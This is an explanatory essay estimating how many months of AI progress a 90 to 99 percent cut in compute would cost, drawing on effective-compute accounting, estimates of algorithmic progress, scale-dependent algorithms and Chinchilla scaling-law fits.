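# Do AI capabilities track effective compute closely enough to convert a compute cut into lost time?

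## What does it mean to convert a compute cut into lost time?

AI developers use computing power (compute) to train and run models. Models have become more capable as developers have used more compute to train them, so several proposals for slowing AI target the supply of chips. Judging these proposals requires converting a compute cut into lost time. For example, how many months of progress would developers lose if they had a tenth of the compute they have now? The standard calculation fits on one line, but its accuracy depends on a few assumptions about what drives AI progress.

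Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made one such proposal in his essay *d/acc* (5 January 2025). His first choice was legal liability for harm from AI. As a stronger measure, he suggested building the capability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would carry a trusted component that lets them run only if three international bodies sign off every week, with no way to authorize one chip and not the others. Consumer hardware would be exempt. Buterin returned to the idea in December 2025 in reply to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause the building of large data centers, as ChainCatcher reported in *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025).

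How long a compute cut lasts and how far it sets AI back are separate quantities, because developers would go on training models with the compute that remained. Buterin treated the two as equal, counting a cut of one to two years as one to two years in which humanity could prepare. But his cut would leave a tenth of the world's compute, which is still a great deal.

### Effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. It has grown because developers use more chips at once, buy better ones and train for longer.

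AI developers have also learned to do more with each operation. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is a little misleading because, as Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), much of the gain probably comes from better training data.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. It equals the FLOP that an older reference method would need for the same result. A developer who uses twice the compute on a method that is twice as efficient quadruples effective compute.

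METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defined this precisely for a forecasting survey in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The quantity is how many times more compute a team with the earlier date's algorithms would need to match the later model, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to a larger compute budget. Matching is hard to judge because no single test compares two models of very different ability well, and the traditional measure, a model's error in predicting text, misses much of what the later stages of training add. METR therefore used an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the relative economic value of the two models.

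Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, kept to text prediction, which allowed them to put a number on algorithmic progress. They fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. On their account, a network with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and D pieces of training text performs as if it had

N_eff = N · exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(b(Y − Y₀)),

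where Y is the year, Y₀ a reference year, and a and b the rates at which methods improve. Training takes about 6·N·D operations, so effective compute is about 6·N_eff·D_eff, and it grows every year even if N and D stand still. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That comes to a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3.

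Some recent work on the economics of AI uses the term differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it for the amount of research work that a stock of chips can supply by running AI models. Converting a compute cut into lost time does not involve that amount.

### From a deficit to a delay

Suppose developers have k times less effective compute than they would otherwise have had, and that effective compute keeps growing by g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Then

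delay in years = log₁₀(k) / g.

The delay is simply the time that ordinary growth needs to make up a factor of k.

If compute has historically grown 4.5x a year and algorithmic progress has contributed another 3x, effective compute has grown 13.5x a year, or 1.13 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a tenfold deficit means a delay of 1/1.13 years, or about 11 months. The long-run totals from Ho and colleagues imply nearly the same pace. By their extrapolation, physical compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023 and algorithms added the equivalent of another 22,000-fold, for a total of 10.3 orders of magnitude in nine years, or 1.15 a year. (They caution that no 22,000-fold gain appears directly in their data.) If we count only the growth in physical compute, a tenfold deficit means a delay of about 18 months.

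The current figure for compute growth is 5x a year. There is much less agreement about the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) includes three estimates between about 3x and 4x a year, one of which is a guess of about 4x by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's best guess, which also tries to account for the later stages of training, is 10x, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates 16x to 60x by tracking the models that reach each level of ability with the least compute.

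| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Delay from a tenfold deficit | Delay from a hundredfold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5x | not counted | 0.65 | 18 months | 37 months |
| 4.5x | 3x | 1.13 | 11 months | 21 months |
| 5x | not counted | 0.70 | 17 months | 34 months |
| 5x | 2x | 1.00 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 5x | 3x | 1.18 | 10 months | 20 months |
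| 5x | 10x | 1.70 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 5x | 50x | 2.40 | 5 months | 10 months |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay from a compute cut, because developers make up the lost compute sooner. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if algorithms keep improving, a single consumer chip might one day be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on compute would stop working.

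The highest rates probably overstate progress at the frontier. Scher measures catching up, and a small model can catch up with little compute by learning from a larger one's outputs, which, as Epoch AI notes, doesn't advance the frontier. More cautious sources give rates near the middle of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 5x a year for compute and 2x to 6x for algorithms, which makes a tenfold deficit worth 8 to 12 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates about 10x a year for everything combined, which makes the same deficit worth one year. Seven to twelve months for a tenfold deficit seems a fair reading of the evidence on past rates.

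The pace may have changed since. A METR team studied progress at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The baseline period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If twice the pace means twice as many orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold deficit now means a delay of five months instead of ten. The evidence is weak, though. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4x (a delay of about seven months) when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of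 the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In the formula, k is the shortfall in training compute, whereas Buterin's 90 to 99 percent refers to all the compute in the world. The two match only if developers keep dividing their chips as before. A company that lost nine-tenths of its chips might well move some of the rest from serving customers to its largest training run, and then k would be less than ten.

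### Why the shape of the curve drops out

It is natural to object that nobody knows how capability depends on compute. Perhaps returns are diminishing, or perhaps abilities arrive in jumps. For the delay, this turns out not to matter:

1. Let capability be f(E), where E is effective compute and f never falls as E rises; a given level of capability then arrives when E reaches some value E*.
2. Under a k-fold deficit the same level arrives when E would have reached k·E*, and growth at g orders of magnitude a year takes log₁₀(k)/g years to get from E* to k·E*, whatever f is.

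The shape of the relationship between compute and ability determines how much ability is missing during the delay. Suppose effective compute without a cut is 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 and grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. A tenfold deficit then delays progress by about ten months in each of the following three cases. If a test score rises by ten points per order of magnitude, models score ten points lower at every date than they would have without the cut. If returns have diminished to one point per order of magnitude, they score one point lower, which users might hardly notice. If an ability appears all at once at 10²⁷ FLOP, nothing is missing until early November 2027, when the ability would have appeared without the cut, and then all of it is missing until September 2028.

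The time lost does depend on how E grows. With steady exponential growth, a tenfold cut in E delays progress by the same number of months whenever it happens. If growth speeds up, as METR's estimate suggests, the same cut causes a shorter delay the later it comes.

### What could break the result

The proof assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that growth continues after the cut as it did before, and both assumptions are doubtful.

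Effective compute may not be a single number. If some algorithms save a larger share of the compute on large training runs than on small ones, a tenfold cut in chips reduces effective compute by more than a factor of ten.

Other inputs may matter too. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. One can always count a case like this as algorithmic progress, but then "algorithms" means everything other than compute, and it is no longer obvious that all of it would keep growing at the old rate during a compute cut.

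The relation is also noisy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in the compute they need to reach a given capability. At 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, 61x corresponds to 18 months, which is longer than the delay from the tenfold cut. So the formula could be accurate for the field as a whole and still be off by more than a year for a particular company.

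Finally, the cut may change g, which would be a different kind of loss from the one in the formula and would need a different calculation.

### A lower level or a slower pace

A level deficit is a one-time shortfall in effective compute while growth continues at the old rate. Under Buterin's proposal, such a deficit would delay capabilities less than one might expect. Suppose the world switches off 90 percent of its chips for one year. Existing models stay as good as they were. New training runs start out with a tenth of the effective compute they would have had, and for about ten months none produces a model better than the old best. In the last two months, new models begin to surpass it. Then the chips come back on. Algorithms have kept improving, so developers return to their old path as soon as they can finish a full-sized training run. A capability due in the first month of the cut arrives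 about ten months late, but one due in the ninth month is only about three months late, because the chips come back on before the full ten-month delay has passed.

A 99 percent cut corresponds to a delay of 20 months, so it would stop frontier progress for the entire year, but it could not hold anything back much beyond the end of the year. Destroying chips could cause a longer delay, because developers would have to replace them, and a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build by Epoch AI's figures.

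In a rate slowdown, progress is slower for as long as compute stays reduced. Researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and some ideas start to help only at a scale they could no longer reach. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* raises both possibilities. It notes that algorithms have contributed about as much as hardware in fields as different as chess engines and linear programming, and tentatively concludes that the two are connected, since the match would otherwise be an odd coincidence. A cut could now also slow progress by reducing the help researchers get from AI, which runs on chips as well. Lorica reports that METR's team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI.

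A level deficit appears in full on the first day of a cut and stays the same size, while a slowdown in algorithmic progress adds to the shortfall for as long as the cut lasts. Suppose a tenfold cut lasts two years and algorithms improve at half their usual speed throughout. At 3x a year they would have gained 0.95 orders of magnitude, but they gain only 0.48. Developers end up 1.48 orders of magnitude short, which is 15 months of progress at the normal pace, compared with ten months from the level deficit alone. Restoring the compute removes the tenfold part of the shortfall. The remainder leaves AI about five months behind its old path permanently, unless researchers can work through the ideas they missed faster than they would have found them the first time.

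## Is effective compute a single quantity?

There is good evidence that the two largest algorithmic improvements of the past decade save a larger share of compute on large training runs than on small ones. If so, a tenfold cut in chips reduces effective compute by more than the tenfold that the ten-month figure assumes. On one plausible set of numbers, accounting for this raises the lost time from ten months to about 14.

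### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Nobody can observe an algorithm's efficiency directly, so Ho and colleagues inferred it from each model's loss (its average error in predicting text) on standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. They assumed that loss falls as a power of effective parameters and effective data, and they counted any improvement that extra parameters and data could not explain as algorithmic progress.

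If β measures how strongly more data lowers the loss, and β_year measures how fast the loss falls each year with the amount of data held fixed, then effective data doubles every (β/β_year)·ln 2 years. The doubling time for effective parameters is calculated the same way. An error in β therefore causes an error in the estimated rate of progress.

The halving time of 8.4 months comes from the first version of the paper. In the final version, Ho and colleagues give 6.1 months for their preferred statistical model, or a 3.9x efficiency gain a year, and 7.5 months across all the statistical models they tried. The interval around the second figure runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, or from 130x to 1.4x a year. They also checked more directly how much compute later language models needed to match two older ones, and found longer halving times of about 12 and 17 months.

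Some models in which better algorithms change the exponent in the scaling law, so that efficiency gains depend on scale, fitted the data nearly as well as the preferred model. The historical data were therefore not enough to tell whether better algorithms multiply every compute budget by the same factor, which is an assumption behind the usual figure of 3x a year.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress have not narrowed the range. In the 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho lists one estimate of 3x a year (with an interval of 2x to 40x) and a study that gives 6x, 10x or 20x depending on the method. The error bars of all the pretraining estimates together span 1.1x to 300x. A few models can change the result a lot. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Taken naively, that implies a fivefold gain every month, or 5¹² (about 240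 million-fold) a year. One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its high rate depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models with a reputation for using compute inefficiently.

A more basic problem is that developers choose how much compute and data to use, and the choice may depend on how good their algorithms are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimates. Suppose a developer with unusually good algorithms collects less data because it can beat its rivals without more. Data will then look less useful than it is, so the estimate of β will be too low and the estimated rate of progress too high. If the developers with the best algorithms also have the most data, both errors are reversed. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent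 a year was estimated at 93 percent in the first case and 16.5 percent in the second.

β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, the gap means that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. If the argument holds, the estimated rate of progress would fall from 3x a year to 1.13x, and a tenfold compute deficit would mean 16 months of lost time instead of ten.

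Ho has since called the objection potentially "devastating" but still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, because quite different methods support that conclusion. For example, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on a standard knowledge test, which works out to a 2x to 5x reduction per year in the compute needed.

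### Better data or better algorithms?

At Ho's best guess of 10x a year, efficiency would have improved a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the gain within a given type of model comes from better training data, and Ho largely agrees. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and they now spend billions of dollars on data. Ho and colleagues' method cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, because both lower the loss in the same way, by increasing how much a model learns per word.

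Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes by experiment. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to using 12x more compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to 3.7x more. Both changes together came to 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, well short of the 44x that comes from multiplying the separate gains.

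This is strong evidence about small models, but Patel and Han doubt that it carries over to large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and need so much text that strict filtering leaves too little. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) cites research finding that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Improvements to the model may be worth more than 3.7x at the frontier, since many of them help keep very large training runs stable.

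Other estimates of the role of data are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost, and guesses that better data contributed 8x, better learning algorithms 5x, and cheaper hardware and faster code the rest. In a comment on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong user who had shared Millidge's argument under its original title now thinks the title overclaims and that compute is the main driver. For a compute cut, the source of a gain matters less than whether the gain remains at a tenth of the compute.

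### Gains that grow with scale

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. This gain is the same at every training budget if the method is scale-independent, but a scale-dependent method might have a gain of 2x on a small run and 1,000x on a very large one.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguished compute-independent from compute-dependent advances in much the same way. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives layer normalization as an example of the first kind and multi-query attention as an example of the second. Layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, has helped models of every size. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, does little for small models and became important only as models grew.

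Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated. They started with ablations, in which one removes a single improvement from a modern model and measures how much more compute the model then needs. Their test model was a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. The gains were modest:

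- 1.87x for a better placement of the normalization step
- 1.67x for the AdamW optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training
- 1.44x for a newer way of encoding the position of words
- 1.17x for a newer activation function
- less than 1.05x for the choice of learning-rate schedule

Until about 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time. At small scale, the full switch from an LSTM to a modern Transformer improved compute efficiency 7.9x, whereas multiplying the gains from the separate changes gives 21.7x. The researchers suspect that removing one part from a modern system does extra damage, which would inflate the separate gains. Published estimates for better data, tokenizers (which split text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) raise the total to 76x, leaving a factor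 of about 290 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and compared how quickly each improved with compute. Every model's loss has a floor that no amount of training removes. The part of the loss above that floor fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. A Transformer with a 2017-style recipe had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements hardly changed the exponent.

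The two curves diverge, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. According to Forethought's summary of the paper's original version, the advantage was about 6x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28x at around 10¹⁷, and extrapolation gave 91x at the compute used to train the first Transformer in 2017.

The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that a more even split works better, at roughly 2.8 times the size and 3.5 times the text. The two rules give similar results for small compute budgets, but the old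 one does worse by comparison as compute grows. Under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the gain from switching is 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46x at 10²⁵. The mistake may have taken two years to notice because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

Drawing on the original paper, Forethought reports that algorithmic efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the path that compute actually took. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, with nearly all of that gain coming from the one-time switch to Transformers.

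Neither number appears in the latest revision, where the total gain between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360x at 2023 compute budgets, but a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only 20x. (The total was 6,930x in the version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.) The total is very sensitive to the scaling exponents. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25 percent smaller than they measured, the total falls to 485x. If it is 25 percent larger, the total rises to 35,860x.

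I would put little weight on any of these totals.

The share of the gain that depends on scale has varied much less across versions. Measured logarithmically, the two changes account for 88 percent of the gain in the latest revision and close to 90 percent in the ICML version. MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the paper, gave 91 percent when it announced the original.

The evidence for the exponents is still thin. Epoch AI points out that the original experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as Transformers. On the other hand, the original analysis may have missed some scale-dependence, because it used a constant 2x gain for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20x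 at 10²⁰, with the gain rising with compute in both.

### What a tenfold cut removes

Take two algorithms with the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Above the same floor, the old one has a loss of a·C^(−0.067) and the new one b·C^(−0.093), where C is training compute and a and b are constants. Setting the two losses equal gives effective compute E, measured against the old algorithm:

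E = m · C^(0.093/0.067) = m · C^1.39,

where m is another constant. Suppose a developer trains the new algorithm with 10²⁶ FLOP and its gain at that scale is 1,000x, so that E is 10²⁹. With a tenth of the compute, the gain falls to about 410x and E to 4.1 × 10²⁷. The developer has lost nine-tenths of the chips and about 96 percent of the effective compute, which is a 24-fold cut.

Converting this into time requires measuring growth against the old algorithm too. If compute grows 5x a year and measured algorithmic progress contributes another 3x, effective compute grows 15x a year. With an exponent of 1.39, growth in compute alone accounts for 9.3x of that. Only the remaining 1.6x comes from new improvements, and the rest of the apparent 3x is the Transformer's growing advantage on larger runs. At 15x a year, a 24-fold deficit takes 14 months to make up, compared with ten months for a tenfold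 deficit. If the gap between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the 14 months would become about 13 or 16.

If we instead measure everything against the new algorithm, the cut is exactly tenfold and effective compute grows only about 7x a year, so the delay is again 14 months. The delay is therefore the same whichever reference algorithm we choose, even though the amount of effective compute changes. The ten-month figure comes from mixing two references, with the cut measured against the new algorithm and the growth against an older one.

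The choice of reference model can greatly change measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more and more compute. The models' efficiency grows 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, if the gain over them is a constant 2x.

The correction can raise the estimated delay from a tenfold cut to 17 months at most, the same as in the calculation that ignores algorithms. The delay would be that long if developers had found nothing new and all measured progress came from using more compute. The correction can also lower the estimate. Gains that shrink with scale, as those from filtering data seem to, are larger after a cut, so a tenfold loss of chips would reduce effective compute less than tenfold.

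### Limits on compute and forecasts of progress

A lasting limit on training compute would also stop the part of algorithmic progress that comes from using existing methods at larger scale. Forethought estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute actually grew, and every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improved 3x a year under the limit, a run at the limit would match a present-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP after about two years. If efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, this would take more than three and a half years. Forethought concludes that such limits would work better than their designers assumed, and that the case for also banning research on algorithms is weaker.

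Its other inference is that if each range of compute has its own set of useful algorithms, past discoveries are weak evidence of how many remain at scales nobody has reached. Progress at constant compute could be slower than people assumed, because it was slower in the past, or faster, because far better algorithms might exist at larger scales. Readers on LessWrong split along these lines. One took the paper as evidence that software alone would not produce an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI). Another answered that if two changes account for 91 percent of progress, nobody knows what a third would do.

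The first inference matters more for a temporary cut. A developer with a tenth of today's compute would train at scales the field reached about 17 months ago and has already explored. The uncertainty about unexplored scales applies mainly to plans that let compute keep growing while holding algorithms back, and Forethought doubts those plans would work. At a large enough scale, even a clumsy version of the Transformer beats an LSTM so clearly that somebody would notice.

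### Does this carry over to later stages of training?

All of Gundlach and colleagues' measurements concern pretraining loss. Since 2024, much of the improvement in AI has come from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Nobody has published a clean measurement of how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

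Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with scale. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. These are reasonable grounds to expect reinforcement learning to become less effective in a compute cut, but they are not enough to estimate an exponent for the formula. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before the 2026 review with little growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms cannot explain that, since their gains rise only when compute does. Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause, and such progress could continue through a cut.

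## How much pretraining loss does a tenfold cut cost?

Pretraining loss has the best-measured relationship to compute of any capability metric. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the standard formula implies that a tenfold cut in compute raises total loss by only about 2 percent, but raises the part of the loss that more training could remove by 43 to 51 percent. It is hard to tell from either figure what the smaller model can no longer do.

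### The formula

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model with a loss of 1.8 nats typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−1.8), or about 17 percent.

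Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that if developers divide their compute well, loss follows

L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Under this law a tenfold cut raises loss by a factor of 10^0.05, or 12 percent, at every scale. The law cannot hold forever, because it has loss falling towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out themselves.

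Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It exists because text is partly unpredictable.
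- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.
- A and B set the size of the two extra terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink.

A fixed compute budget limits the product N·D, so a developer has to trade size against text. The exponent for compute follows from the best trade:

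1. At the best split, making the model 1 percent larger lowers the loss by as much as using 1 percent less text raises it. This happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
2. N^α and D^β therefore grow in proportion. Since N·D equals C/6, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)).
3. Putting these back into the formula gives L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

### What the cut costs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. These values give a compute exponent of 0.155, so a tenfold cut in compute multiplies the loss above the floor, E, by 10^0.155, or 1.43.

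In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot, and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These values give an exponent of 0.178, so a tenfold compute cut multiplies the loss above E by 1.51.

The replication is more believable. One of the lead authors later confirmed that the original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original coefficients also imply that the best models train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the replication implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

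| Compute before the cut | Coefficients | Loss before | Loss after | Rise above the floor | Rise in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.295 | 2.553 | 43% | 11% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.306 | 2.553 | 51% | 11% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.900 | 1.988 | 43% | 4.7% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.960 | 2.032 | 51% | 3.7% |
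| 10²⁶ FLOP | Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.795 | 1.838 | 43% | 2.4% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.880 | 1.912 | 51% | 1.7% |

The two sets of coefficients nearly agree at 10²¹ FLOP, where there were data to fit. The rows for 10²⁶ FLOP are extrapolations. On the replication's figures, a tenfold cut from 10²⁶ FLOP would lower the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct token from 15.3 percent to 14.8 percent. A hundredfold cut from the same level would roughly double the loss above the floor and raise total loss by 4 to 6 percent.

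These numbers assume that the developer shrinks both the model and the training text by a factor of about three. A developer who instead kept the old model size and used a tenth of the text would do only modestly worse, with the loss above the floor rising by 50 or 64 percent rather than 43 or 51.

The percentage rise in loss above the floor depends on where the floor is set. A higher floor makes the same fall in loss a larger share of what remains above it, so the exponent is larger. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys scaling studies and reports that nearly all of them find an exponent of about 0.05 when no floor is assumed. Gundlach and colleagues trained much smaller Transformers and found an exponent of 0.093 above their floor, which means a tenfold compute cut would raise the loss above that floor by 24 percent.

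The percentage rise in total loss also depends on the text. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding a string of random tokens to every passage. This would raise every model's loss by the same amount, so any difference between models would be a smaller share of the total, even though their abilities had not changed. Real texts also differ in how much of their content is unpredictable. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI company Magic, reports its models' loss on mathematical reasoning in bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. Loss was 0.587 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 0.647 at 10²³, so a tenfold cut raises loss by 10 percent on this text, more than twice the figure in the table.

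None of this changes the delay, which stays at ten to 14 months whether one calls the loss 2 percent or 50 percent.

### Predicting loss before training

Developers use these formulas to forecast a large model's loss from smaller models, which is a good test of whether the formulas hold. In the best-known case, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began. It fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the prediction highly accurate but gives no percentage error, and OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute.

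Marin, an open project that publishes its training experiments, has since run a stricter test by registering its forecasts in advance. According to its model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 0.2 percent, using 300 times less compute than the run. It then registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with the same training compute. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the finished model had a lower loss than forecast.

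Other recent predictions have been nearly as accurate. The formula in *InfoLaw* (2026), which also accounts for data quality and repetition, predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent. The approach also works outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists forecast the loss of five particle-physics models to within 1 percent. Those models were trained with up to 113 times more compute than any model used in the fit.

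Near the floor, a small error in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 percent change in total loss corresponds to a three- to fourfold change in compute, or roughly half a year of progress at 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. Marin's error of 0.2 percent at 10²³ FLOP corresponds to about 10 percent of the compute, or two weeks. As models approach the floor, forecasts of loss must become more accurate to remain equally useful for measuring time.

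A good forecast also depends partly on luck. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched for all the curves that fit each of four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard method's curve, then extended them to 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, which is equivalent to 12 to 22 months of progress. Part of the spread arose because the standard method did not find the best fit, but better fitting does not always remove the spread. In an artificial example, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

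These are the extreme cases, and Marin's result suggests that a carefully planned set of small runs can do much better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the Chinchilla formula itself in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They deliberately distorted the recorded model sizes and found that the main results held up despite sizable errors.

The ambiguity matters little for models trained during a cut, because developers would already have experience at that scale, but it matters more for estimating the pretraining loss of the larger models that the cut prevented.

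### What a breakdown could mean

People who say that scaling laws are breaking down can mean at least four things, and only some of them would affect the conversion of a compute cut into lost time.

The exponent might change, so that each tenfold increase in compute removes a smaller share of the remaining loss than before. Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, when the loss reached about 1.7 nats. Their rule for dividing compute increased the amount of text so slowly that there would eventually be too little to reach the predicted loss. They suggested that 1.7 nats might be the lowest loss language models could reach, but warned that the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

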